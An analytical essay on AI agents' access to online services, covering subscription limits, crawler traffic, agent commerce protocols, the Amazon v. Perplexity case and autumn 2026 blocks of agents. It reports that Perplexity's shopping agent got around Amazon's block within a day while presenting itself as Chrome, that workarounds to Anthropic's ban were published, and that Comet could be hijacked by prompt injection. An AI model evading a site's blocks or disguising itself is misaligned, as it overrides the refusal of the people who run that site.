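It is doubtful that a company would spend its priority fees on more capacity. At 90% load, a request with priority waits 11.6 seconds less than one without, but at 50% the difference is only 0.6 seconds, so a company that builds enough servers has little advantage left to sell. Using the same kind of queue, the economists Jay Pil Choi and Byung-Cheol Kim showed in 2010 that an internet provider allowed to sell priority may have less reason to expand its network than one that has to treat all traffic equally. Competition weakens the incentive for AI companies to limit capacity, since customers tired of waiting can send their requests elsewhere, unless rivals are also short of computers.

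### The American argument over internet fast lanes

Choi and Kim wrote about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In 2015 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic, or speeding some of it up for payment. A new majority on the commission repealed the rules, and they lapsed in June 2018. The FCC voted to restore them in April 2024, but a federal appeals court suspended the new rules before they took effect and struck them down on 2 January 2025. The court held that the FCC lacked the authority to regulate broadband in this way, but did not decide whether paid fast lanes are harmful. California and some other states still have their own bans.

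Supporters of a ban point out that many American homes have only one or two fast internet providers, so websites can reach those homes only through them. A large video service could pay for a fast lane that a new competitor could not afford, which might protect the large service for years. Supporters also fear that providers would let ordinary service deteriorate to make the fast lane worth buying, and the table shows how strong that incentive could be.

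Opponents of net neutrality reply that some traffic is more urgent than others. Delay harms a video call or a remote medical consultation more than an email, and a ban on paid priority stops callers from paying for the speed they need. Opponents add that large websites already buy speed legally. Netflix, for example, places servers holding copies of its films inside internet providers' networks, much as trading firms place theirs beside an exchange. They also note that the feared fast lanes did not become common after the 2018 repeal of the federal ban. That is some evidence against the worst predictions, but state bans and the chance that the federal ban would return also gave providers reason to hold back.

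AI services differ from broadband in two ways that make paid priority easier to defend. Developers can choose among several AI companies and switch from one request to the next. They also pay to speed up their own requests, whereas a website that buys a fast lane pays an internet provider whose subscribers have already paid for access. The concern about newcomers still applies, though. A start-up that depends on standard requests competes with established firms that reserved capacity years ahead, and its customers wait longer at peak times.

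### Agents on flat-rate subscriptions

Many people pay a flat monthly fee to use AI models, so light users subsidize heavy ones. Exchange rebates create a similar cross-subsidy. This worked reasonably well while people typed the requests. The Next Web (2026) reports that an agent running all day in OpenClaw, a popular open-source tool, can use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of requests at API prices. The lower figure equals five months of Anthropic's $200 monthly subscription.

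In April 2026 Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans to run outside agent tools. Subscribers who wanted to keep using those tools had to pay by use. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, the company's own programming agent, said subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). Anthropic had already reduced what subscribers could do at peak hours. Axios notes that heavy use by agents can leave less capacity for everyday users. As the table shows, the average wait more than doubles if agents push the load from 90% to 95%.

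The ban applied to other companies' agents, however, while Claude Code kept running on the same subscriptions. The ban therefore privileged Anthropic's own agent as much as it protected people. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, whom OpenAI had hired, urged Anthropic to reconsider and published ways around the ban.

Later events support the claim that capacity was short. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that in May Anthropic rented Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic used the capacity to double Claude Code's limits for each five-hour period and end the peak-hour reduction for individual subscribers, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. But a shortage does not explain why the rule distinguished between tools. A limit on total use, regardless of which company's software customers used, would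 have protected other customers equally well.

Anthropic has since moved towards such a limit. In May it announced that subscriptions would work with outside agents again, but through a separate allowance of credits, VentureBeat reported. It put that plan on hold on 15 June. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, outside agents now count towards the same limits as the subscriber's other use. Someone who leaves an agent running uses up their own allowance, which protects other users whether a person or a program sends the requests.

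Paying more still buys higher usage limits. In October, Anthropic removed the five-hour cap for verified accounts on its $200 plan but kept the weekly limit (EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026)). The five-hour cap remained on the $100 plan.

### Automated traffic on free services

Free websites have even less protection against heavy automated traffic. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used to deliver images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of programs collecting material for AI models. These programs are crawlers, which copy pages in bulk, rather than agents doing a task for one person, but they strain servers in the same way.

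Bots accounted for about 35% of the Wikimedia Foundation's page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. The foundation keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers. People mostly read those pages. Crawlers also request obscure ones, which have to come from the main data centres at greater cost. When former president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Traffic roughly doubled, and some of the foundation's connections were full for about an hour, partly because crawlers were already using much of the spare capacity.

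Wikimedia responded by limiting or blocking the heaviest crawlers, and it set a target of cutting their bandwidth by 30%. It also sells a separate high-volume feed to companies including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Readers have reason to welcome this access privilege, since it takes heavy traffic off the servers they use and helps to pay for those servers.

Sites that host programmers' code had similar trouble. Drew DeVault, the founder of SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that he was spending anywhere from a fifth to all of his working time each week dealing with aggressive crawlers, and that the site was having dozens of short outages a week. In May 2025 GitHub, the largest such site, tightened its limits on visitors who had not logged in. These limits ration access by identity, as governments do with appointments, and have little effect on people who already have an account.

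GNOME, a free-software project, made each visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before the visitor could see the project's code. In one two-and-a-half-hour period, only about 3% of 81,000 requests passed, which suggests that nearly all the rest came from bots. The puzzle takes a moment on a new laptop, but some people on phones reported waiting a minute or more. A crawler's owner can pay for the computing if the data are valuable enough, so such a test may shut out people with old devices before it shuts out a rich company's programs.

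Human attention is harder to expand than server capacity. Curl, a free program that many devices use to transfer data, offered rewards for reports of security flaws. AI tools made plausible reports easy to write, and by July 2025 only about one in twenty of that year's reports had described a real flaw. A few volunteers had to read them all. The project ended the rewards in January 2026, so people who find real flaws no longer get paid either.

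## Protocols and checkouts built for agents only

An online shop can limit or block automated visitors, or it can build an interface that only software uses. Since late 2024, technology companies have published several agent protocols, which are shared standards that AI agents use to find, identify themselves to, or pay other systems. Before that, an agent usually had to buy things the way a person does, by reading a web page and clicking its buttons.

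### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a person asks an agent to send a friend flowers for less than $40. The agent has to find a florist, identify itself, place the order and pay.

The agent can find the florist through MCP, a standard that some government data services also use. Aldridge writes that Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded. Agents can search more than 1 billion products through the MCP service of Shopify, whose software runs millions of online shops, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents*. A person can find the same florist with a web search but will compare far fewer shops.

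The agent then identifies itself. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that Google launched in January 2026, every request includes a link to a profile of the company behind the agent. The florist publishes a profile too, and its computer uses only the functions that both profiles list (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining UCP*). Anyone can copy a link, so a shop may also ask the company to sign each request with a secret key. The shop then checks the signature with a public key that the company has published. A valid signature proves which company sent the request, but not that the customer wanted the flowers.

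ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, would help agents that have no well-known company behind them. It sets up three public registries for agents' identities, feedback from their clients, and the results of independent checks on their work. People don't need to register this way, because most shops sell to anyone with a working card.

Two competing standards handle the order itself. Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. Google developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined UCP's governing council in April 2026, so Stripe and Meta are now involved in both.

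Rijo describes Google's demonstration of a Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) order at a flower shop. The agent requests a $35 bouquet and applies the discount code 10OFF. The shop replies with a price of 3500, a discount of 350 and a total of 3150, all in whole cents to avoid rounding. UCP's *Checkout Capability* then requires the agent to hand over to an ordinary screen where the customer checks the details and places the order, unless the customer has authorised the purchase in advance through an extension.

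The customer might pay with ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The agent uses a token that stands in for the card number, and the customer approves each purchase with Face ID, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) adds that customers keep their card's rewards and its protection in eligible disputes. So far OpenAI offers the wallet only to Pro subscribers in the United States.

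Sellers of data and other digital services can use x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025. The agent needs no account with the seller. It requests a file, and the server returns a price. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar, and repeats the request with the payment attached. A third party settles the payment, and the server sends the file.

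| Step | Standard or product | Who is behind it | Can a person do the same by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a shop or tool | MCP | Agentic AI Foundation | Yes, more slowly |
| Prove identity | ERC-8004 | A draft in Ethereum's public standards process | A card or an account is enough |
| Place the order | ACP | Stripe, OpenAI and Meta | Yes, on the shop's site, though the price may differ |
| Place the order | UCP | A council that includes Google, Shopify and Amazon | Yes, on the shop's site, though the price may differ |
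| Pay by card | ChatGPT Wallet | OpenAI and three card networks | Yes, with the same card |
| Pay by stablecoin | x402 | Coinbase | Only if the seller also has an ordinary page |

A person can therefore still buy the flowers without any of these systems. The most likely exception is x402, at the end of the table. A publisher could use it to sell an article to agents for five cents while offering people only a $10 monthly subscription.

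### The missing rule for scarce goods

If the florist has ten bouquets left and 40 agents each ask for one at the same moment, MCP, x402 and ERC-8004 do not determine which ten agents get one, as Aldridge found.

UCP has a standard out-of-stock message for agents that miss out, but the florist's own software determines who gets the item. The simplest software serves requests in the order they arrive. Shops rarely have to explain how they break ties, whereas a stock exchange publishes its rule and regulators check it.

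A long checkout window can make the problem worse. A UCP checkout stays open for six hours unless the shop sets another limit. If the florist puts a bouquet aside for each open checkout, a reseller whose agents open ten of them at 9 a.m. can stop everyone else from buying one until 3 p.m. without buying any itself. Bots held seats at Garth Brooks's Kansas City show in a similar way.

Aldridge proposes a method for allocating such goods. Each agent would report how much its user cares about a few features, such as sound quality and battery life in headphones, and would not have to rank every product. The method finds the combination of features on which the products differ most, scores products and buyers on it, and gives the highest-scoring products to the highest-scoring buyers.

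She tested it with ten simulated shopping agents and ten pairs of headphones. When all ten shoppers had mainstream tastes, a built-in check showed that no fixed assignment could leave all of them better off than a random draw. When four had unusual tastes, the method achieved 99.1% of the greatest possible total satisfaction, but one shopper did worse than it would have in a random draw and could have gained by misreporting its preferences. Only 22 of 100 randomly generated markets passed the check. The method therefore helps least when everyone wants the same thing, as with concert tickets, which sellers still have to allocate by price, queue or lottery.

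### Different terms for different routes

Google's Direct Offers comes closest to a special price for those who shop through AI. Srinivasan (2026), in *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed*, announced it as a way for retailers to show "exclusive offers", such as 20% off, to people who seem ready to buy while using AI Mode, Google's AI search. If the florist took part, the $35 bouquet would cost $28 in AI Mode, while a customer on the florist's own site might pay the full price. But Google shows the offers to people, and anyone can use AI Mode without an agent. Google's *Direct Offers* now advertises them for ordinary search as well.

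UCP would also let a shop lower its price or open up restricted products based on claims that an agent's platform attaches about the customer, such as membership of a loyalty scheme or the use of a particular card. The shop must verify each claim before it completes the sale. The same function that gives a student 10% off could give a discount to customers of one AI company, though the fact that the design allows this is not evidence that shops do it.

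A shop's choice of protocol can also affect which sellers a person sees. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, a way to buy within ChatGPT. One factor in which sellers ChatGPT showed for a product was whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025). A florist that hadn't enabled it might have been harder to find than a competitor with the same price.

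Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened in January 2026, let people read but allowed only AI agents to post. The restriction did people little harm, since they could post elsewhere or tell an agent what to write. It was also hard to enforce, because a person could write a message and have a program submit it.

### Shops that joined without deciding to

Someone else may set the terms for merchants, too. Earlier in 2026, a shop that wanted UCP checkout on Google had to fill in an interest form, according to Google's *About Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) integration in Merchant Center*. It also had to mark each product as eligible because the setting was off by default, according to Google's *Prepare your Merchant Center account*.

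In September Google emailed Shopify merchants to say that customers could now buy their products in AI Mode and in Gemini, Google's AI assistant. "Eligible products are automatically included," it wrote, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Merchant Center Notifications For Native Checkout*. Merchants could switch the feature off in their Shopify settings. Google told them that they would keep their customer relationships and data. But a shopper who buys a bouquet in Gemini never visits the florist's site, where they might also have bought a vase.

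Since 28 September, agents in a shopper's browser have been able to change the delivery address at a Shopify checkout, apply a discount code and, once the shopper agrees, place the order. Shopify announced that merchants had nothing to configure, and its documentation does not describe a way to turn the feature off (McSaveney, 2026, *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*). By default, Shopify also shared eligible stores' products with Meta's AI shopping channel on the day it opened (Manic, 2026, *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel*).

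Automatic enrolment helps small shops. A florist with no programmers can sell through the same channels as Walmart and remain the legal seller. But Neely (2026), in *Agentic commerce defaults*, argues that platforms now set the terms through opt-out settings that they can change on their own. He also cites Amazon's Buy for Me agent, which buys from other retailers' sites unless they email Amazon to refuse. Shops outside the favoured platforms must instead wait for access. In the United States they can choose their checkout options on Google only after Google selects them, and shops in Canada and Australia must wait until 2027, according to Rijo (2026), in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub*.

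### The case for separate channels

An agent that works through a web page can misread it. A protocol replaces the page with fixed fields and rules for what to do when something does not match. In one example from the UCP specification, an agent orders 2.75 pounds of steel fasteners from a supplier that sells by the kilogram. The supplier must either convert the order to 1.25 kg and display the change, or reject it. Neither side may convert the quantity without disclosing it. A shop can also attach an allergy warning that the agent's platform must show beside the product and may not hide. A platform that cannot show the warning this way has to send the customer to the shop's own page.

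Separate channels should also reduce the load on servers, since an order takes a few short messages, while an agent in a browser may load many pages of images that no one sees. A shop that can recognise agents also doesn't need to test human visitors with puzzles like GNOME's.

*Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) describes the obstacles that agents meet without such channels. In its example, an imaginary entrepreneur, Sam, has to fill in web forms, choose passwords and enter a code sent to his phone for one service after another. An agent doing Sam's work must either stop for a human at each step or pose as one. Both researchers work at a company that sells payment tools for agents, so they have a stake in the argument, but anyone who has opened an online account will recognise the obstacles. OpenAI's advice on ChatGPT Wallet also supports the paper's description,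 since it asks businesses to make sure that their sites do not block agents by accident and that their fraud checks recognise agents' purchases as legitimate.

A channel where agents can identify themselves openly gives them less reason to disguise themselves. Some reason remains, because an identified agent can be easier to refuse or overcharge.

### Gatekeepers and the human route

Agent-only checkouts may lead shops to neglect the pages that people use. Suppose a florist spends $60,000 a year on its website and takes 20,000 orders through it, or $3 an order. If 15,000 of those orders move to agents, the site costs $12 for each remaining order. The florist then has reason to spend less on the site, and a worse site drives more customers to agents.

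So far, the protocols depend on pages made for people. If an order needs information that the protocol cannot carry, or needs the customer's review, UCP requires the shop to supply a link where the customer can continue. Google's Universal Cart, which collects products from different shops, lets people pay inside the cart or move to the shop's site (Southern, 2026, *Google's Universal Cart Is Live*). In March 2026, OpenAI let merchants use their own checkouts instead of Instant Checkout, because its first version had not been flexible enough (OpenAI, 2026, *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT*). But if few people use the pages made for them, shops may not maintain them well.

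Platforms already restrict which agents can complete a purchase. On Shopify's developer forum, the maker of an agent platform reported that Shopify's system accepted every field of a checkout but then marked it "ineligible for completion via API", so the customer had to finish on the merchant's site (*Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*). There may be good reasons for such a refusal, such as preventing fraud. But if large AI companies' agents can complete orders and a newcomer's cannot, customers will drift towards the large companies even if the newcomer's agent serves them better.

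### When software uses every right in full

Many consumer terms are generous because few people take full advantage of them. Nijland (2026), who runs a payments consultancy, gives the example of refundable airline tickets. Few travellers bother to book several flights, watch the prices and cancel all but the cheapest, but an agent can do this every time.

Suppose 100 travellers each need a hotel room for one night, the hotels allow free cancellation, and each cancellation costs a hotel $20. If one traveller in five cancels a booking, the cost is $400, or $4 per traveller, which the hotels build into their prices. Now suppose 30 of the travellers use agents that each hold three rooms and later release two. Those agents make 60 cancellations and the other 70 travellers still make 14, so the cost rises to $1,480, or $14.80 per traveller, and every room costs $10.80 more. If holding extra rooms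 saves each traveller with an agent $25, they still come out $14.20 ahead, while the 70 without agents pay $10.80 more even though they cancel no more often than before.

The hotels could charge $20 per cancellation instead. The agents would then stop holding spare rooms, since the $40 in fees would be more than the $25 they save, and room prices would fall again. But travellers who cancel because of illness, whom free cancellation was meant to protect, would also pay $20. A limit on bookings per customer would be kinder to them, but one hotel cannot see that an agent is also holding rooms at two others.

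Nijland's evidence that this will happen comes from human shoppers. American retailers took back $890 billion of goods in 2024, and two-thirds of them introduced return fees within a year. Between 5% and 8% of customers accounted for 35–45% of returns, yet the tighter policies applied to everyone. Heavy use by a minority can therefore worsen terms for the majority, but this is not evidence that agents have begun to have that effect. The effect will probably reach hotel rooms, flights and free trials before clothes, because a person still has to send clothes back.

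### Keeping an equivalent route open for people

One possible rule would allow channels for agents only if a person can get the same goods by hand, at the same price and on the same terms, even if it takes longer. This is less drastic than banning separate channels, which would push agents back to clicking through web pages and posing as people. It is stricter than requiring disclosure, under which the florist's customers would learn that agents pay less but still couldn't get the lower price.

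The rule would prohibit the publisher from selling single articles only through x402. It would probably permit Direct Offers, since people can reach them without an agent, but would forbid the same discount if only one company's agents could claim it. A regulator could check compliance by sending a person and an agent to buy the same basket at the same moment, which is much easier than inspecting the shop's software.

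The main drawback of requiring the same price for agents and people is that a shop could not reward customers for ordering in a way that costs it less. If an order from an agent costs a florist $1 less to handle, a $1 discount harms nobody, because people who order by hand pay only for the extra work. A looser rule could allow price differences up to the saving, but outsiders would struggle to check the florist's figures, and people who cannot use an agent would pay more for something they did not choose.

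Equal prices are also not enough when goods run out. If agents buy all of a florist's Valentine's Day roses in the first second, people get none, even though the price is the same for everyone. For scarce goods, the rule would have to cover timing too. The florist could take orders for an hour and then draw lots among verified customers, as with campsites. Few people ordering roses for next week would mind the wait.

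The rule would not help the 70 travellers in the hotel example, because if every hotel ends free cancellation, people and agents have identical terms. Protecting those travellers would take a different measure, such as a fee that starts with a customer's second cancellation in a month, and the hotels would have to share records to enforce it.

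## Amazon v. Perplexity and the websites that shut agents out

Some shops build checkouts that only software can use, but others serve people and block the software those people send. The leading court case on this blocking concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Its AI agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's own account.

Suppose a customer who has logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to buy a kettle for less than $30. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with an instruction, such as which link to open. The customer's browser opens the link, Amazon sends a new page, and the Assistant takes another screenshot. This continues until the browser places the order. Amazon's computers communicate only with the customer's browser, not with Perplexity's servers, a fact that later decided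 the appeal.

Every browser sends a label, called a user-agent string, with its requests, and Comet's label named Google Chrome. Other browsers built on Chrome's open-source code, such as Brave, do the same, so the label alone is weak evidence of deceit. But Amazon had asked Perplexity to identify its agent. Amazon's lawyer wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Amazon blocked the Assistant in August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

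Perplexity had a commercial reason not to identify its agent. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that followed both rules could have looked at the kettle but not bought it from the customer's account.

Kaba also complained that the Assistant might miss the best price and did not let customers add an item to an existing delivery. The letter cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet by planting instructions for the agent in a web page or link, a technique called prompt injection. Perplexity answered that passwords stay on the user's computer. It said Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

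### What the courts decided

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The central question seemed to be whose authorisation counts, since customers had agreed to the Assistant's visits but Amazon had not.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept using Facebook with its users' consent after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. The order barred Perplexity from using agents to enter Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The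 order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it on 17 March, the day it was due to begin, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

The appeals court threw out the injunction on 4 August, holding that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon at all. "Whoever" in the statute means a person, and the court said the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Access means entering a computer system, and only the customer's browser had entered Amazon's. The court did not say whether a customer's permission outweighs a website's refusal.

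Perplexity had compared the Assistant to a browser's address autofill. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant, so its actions were Perplexity's, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026). The court acknowledged the servers' instructions and that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), but still treated the customer as the one who entered Amazon's site. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users of AI browsers criminals.

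The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. In the judges' view, the claim that the Assistant might choose a worse price or product was abstract, and Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not persuade them, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

### What the ruling leaves open

The decision concerns two anti-hacking laws, and it rests on the evidence at an early stage of one case and on how Comet works. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that a court might rule differently if the agent's maker communicated directly with the website. Perplexity's earlier product, Buy with Pro, would be a likely candidate for a different ruling. According to Kaba, in late 2024 it placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed.

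The court said in a footnote that Amazon may also enforce its terms of use. hiQ Labs, which collected public profiles from LinkedIn, won an important CFAA ruling from the same appeals court but then lost on LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. Ropes & Gray adds that websites can still use technical defences, such as detecting bots and limiting requests. The decision does not oblige Amazon to serve an agent that it recognises.

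If the customer is the one who enters Amazon, the customer may also be the one who breaks its terms. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this problem in his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Goldman thinks it would be bad if people had to check whether they were allowed to visit every site they use. But he expects no easy answer, because Amazon had made its wishes plain and site owners need some legal power to keep out attackers.

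Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless". The court left its ruling in place on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the opinion's statement that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, which is based on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about its servers. Proving that accusation would undermine the fact the August ruling depended on.

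### The blocks of autumn 2026

Amazon also resumed blocking agents. On 20 September it shut out Muse, an assistant Meta had just launched, and customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent had broken Amazon's terms. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says it keeps those details in secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

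Other companies followed within weeks. The Verge reported on 17 October that banks, an airline and a review site were blocking agents. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (Neely, 2026) summarises The Verge's findings. *银行封杀AI Agent，不是怕被盗，是怕1.6万亿存款被AI搬家* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, draws on Financial Times reporting.

| Company | Reported restriction | Reason or condition |
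|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab | Agents may not enter customers' accounts | Security |
| Citi, Bank of America | Limits on agents' access to accounts | Security, and fear of losing deposits |
| Delta | Agents cannot book tickets | No booking link for outside agents |
| Yelp | Admits only agents that pay | A licence for its data |
| Booking | Refuses agents | Its competitor Expedia works with them |

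Some of these blocks may be accidents. Delta did not confirm that it blocks any particular agent on purpose, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Engadget article. Muse ran into checks even at Walmart, a Meta partner. Parvez notes in the Engadget article, *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (2026), that sites can mistake agents for crawlers. Neely expects more sites to ask human visitors to prove they are not robots, so the blocking may also burden people without agents.

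### Security and lost revenue

Security is a more serious concern for a bank than for a shop, because a customer can return an unwanted purchase but may never recover money sent to a fraudster. Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan's finance chief, said in October that some agents log in with customers' passwords, read the screen and move money. A bank that receives the right password cannot easily tell whether the customer, the customer's agent or a thief entered it. Barnum warned that customers who share their details may be liable for what an agent does.

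This objection is to shared passwords and screen-reading, though, not to agents as such. A bank could meet it by giving agents their own credentials, with a spending limit, that the customer can cancel. A temporary ban while the bank builds such a system is easier to justify than a permanent one.

Companies also have a financial reason to block agents. Shops earn money from advertisements that an agent skips, and airlines from the seat upgrades and baggage they offer during booking. Suppose a shop makes $2 on a kettle and $1.50 from the advertisements a shopper sees before buying it. If 100 customers send agents, the shop earns $200. If it blocks the agents, it earns $3.50 from each customer who visits the site themselves and nothing from those who go elsewhere, so it earns more by blocking only if at least 58 of the 100 visit.

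Meta responded to the blocks by arguing that a site that turns away an agent also turns away the customer behind it. This is a good argument when customers would readily go elsewhere, because the shop then loses by blocking. But Amazon has a huge range and loyal subscribers, so it can expect many customers to come back. It also has a large advertising business to protect, with sales of about $56 billion in 2024. Meta's argument is therefore weakest against the largest platforms, whose blocks affect the most people.

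A fee of $1.50 per order would leave the shop in the example as well off as if the customer had visited in person. Yelp's offer to admit agents under a paid licence works on the same principle. The customer would probably pay the fee through the price of the agent. That is not obviously unfair, because without the fee, shoppers who skip the advertisements would get a price that other shoppers' attention helps to fund.

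At the banks, much of the revenue at stake comes from customers' inertia. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in accounts that pay no interest. Huxiu calculates that paying 1.5% on that money would cost them about $24 billion a year. At that rate, an agent that moved a customer's $10,000 out of such an account would shift $150 a year from the bank to the customer, so from the public's point of view the bank's loss is a poor reason to block agents.

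Speed makes deposits a harder case, though. Banks lend out most of what they hold and rely on customers not to withdraw their money all at once. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a single day, mostly by phone and computer, and the bank failed. Agents that watch the same rates and headlines could withdraw money faster and with much less cause. In the simulations of fund withdrawals by AI investors, some programs withdrew together, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously, though not evidence about real banks.

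### Platforms with agents of their own

Amazon runs agents too. Rufus recommends products and manages shopping baskets on Amazon's site, and Buy for Me buys goods from other retailers' sites for customers who stay in Amazon's app. Perplexity said that Amazon's lawsuit was meant to suppress a competing product. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) told the appeals court that letting websites police the tools people use to reach them would harm competition and the open internet.

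Amazon argues that shopping agents should behave like restaurant delivery apps, which it says "operate openly" and respect a restaurant's decision to stay out. The comparison has some force, because since 2021 California has required delivery apps to have a restaurant's agreement before they take orders for it. But a delivery app lists the restaurant on its own platform and deals with the customer itself, whereas the Assistant uses the customer's existing Amazon account, as a human assistant might.

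Amazon holds itself to a looser standard than it sets for others. Shops have to opt out of Buy for Me, while other companies' agents may not buy from Amazon without its agreement. Amazon could fairly answer that Perplexity knew Amazon had refused to allow Comet and carried on anyway. If Amazon stops when a retailer objects, it follows the rule it expects others to follow, but a small shop that has never heard of Buy for Me cannot object.

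A platform that favours its own agent may still have honest security concerns, because it can inspect that agent but not a competitor's. A useful test is whether an outside agent could get in by meeting the same conditions as the platform's own agent. Amazon's stated demands fail this test because an agent that identifies itself still has to accept Amazon's decision about whether to admit it. Anthropic's April 2026 ban on outside agents also failed, because it exempted Claude Code.

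The SEC can make an exchange justify unequal terms, but no regulator approves a shop's terms for agents, and US antitrust law seldom requires a company to deal with a competitor. Platforms therefore mostly decide for themselves which agents to admit and on what terms. Customers may then need a different agent for each shop, and so lose the ability to compare shops that made an agent worth having.

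### If a person may do it, may their software?

Perplexity's case rests on delegation. Customers have always been free to shop online with tools, such as a browser that fills in forms or a screen reader, and they may ask a relative to buy something for them. Perplexity argues that an agent is one more tool, so a site that admits the customer has no ground to refuse the agent.

The argument is persuasive for a single purchase of a well-stocked item. When an agent buys one of 5,000 kettles, no other customer misses out, so blocking the agent protects nobody in a queue. The block does harm the people who find the site hardest to use, such as those who cannot see the screen or hold a mouse, and they would have the best reason to reject it.

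The argument that an agent shares its user's permission to visit a site becomes weaker as speed and volume rise. A customer who checks a price by hand three times a day loads three pages, while an agent that checks every minute loads 1,440. If a million customers switch to such agents, the shop has to serve 1.44 billion pages a day instead of 3 million, without selling any more. The shop agreed to visits at a person's pace, and that permission does not obviously extend to 480 times as many, even though each one is harmless.

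Scarce goods raise the same difficulty for other customers, as ticket bots and driving-test resellers showed. Goldman cites a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce seats. He asks whether, under the reasoning in Perplexity's favour, Ticketmaster would now have to pursue the brokers instead. A court could avoid that result by considering how much a software company helps its users, but nobody knows where it would draw the line.

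An agent also differs from a relative because Perplexity's servers determine each step it takes, so the customer delegates to Perplexity as well as to a tool. One flaw can affect every user at once, because a hidden instruction that works on one copy of Comet might work on all of them, whereas a stranger who tricks a shopper gets only that shopper's password.

These objections justify limits on what agents do, but most don't justify excluding them. A cap on page loads per customer deals with the 1,440 price checks, whether a person or a program makes them, and a purchase limit per verified customer deals with the tickets. A right to delegate what customers could do by hand, in roughly the same amounts, would protect the person buying a kettle without opening the shop to unlimited traffic. Any greater speed or volume would need the shop's consent, perhaps for a fee.

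### How banking law treats the same problem

Banks have dealt with this for longer than shops. Budgeting apps used to ask customers for their bank passwords, log in as them and copy what was on the screen. Section 1033 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires banks to give customers their account information in electronic form on request. The act defines a consumer to include an agent, trustee or representative acting for that person. Congress was thinking of human and corporate agents, but the wording supports the idea that someone's right of access can also be used by whoever acts for them.

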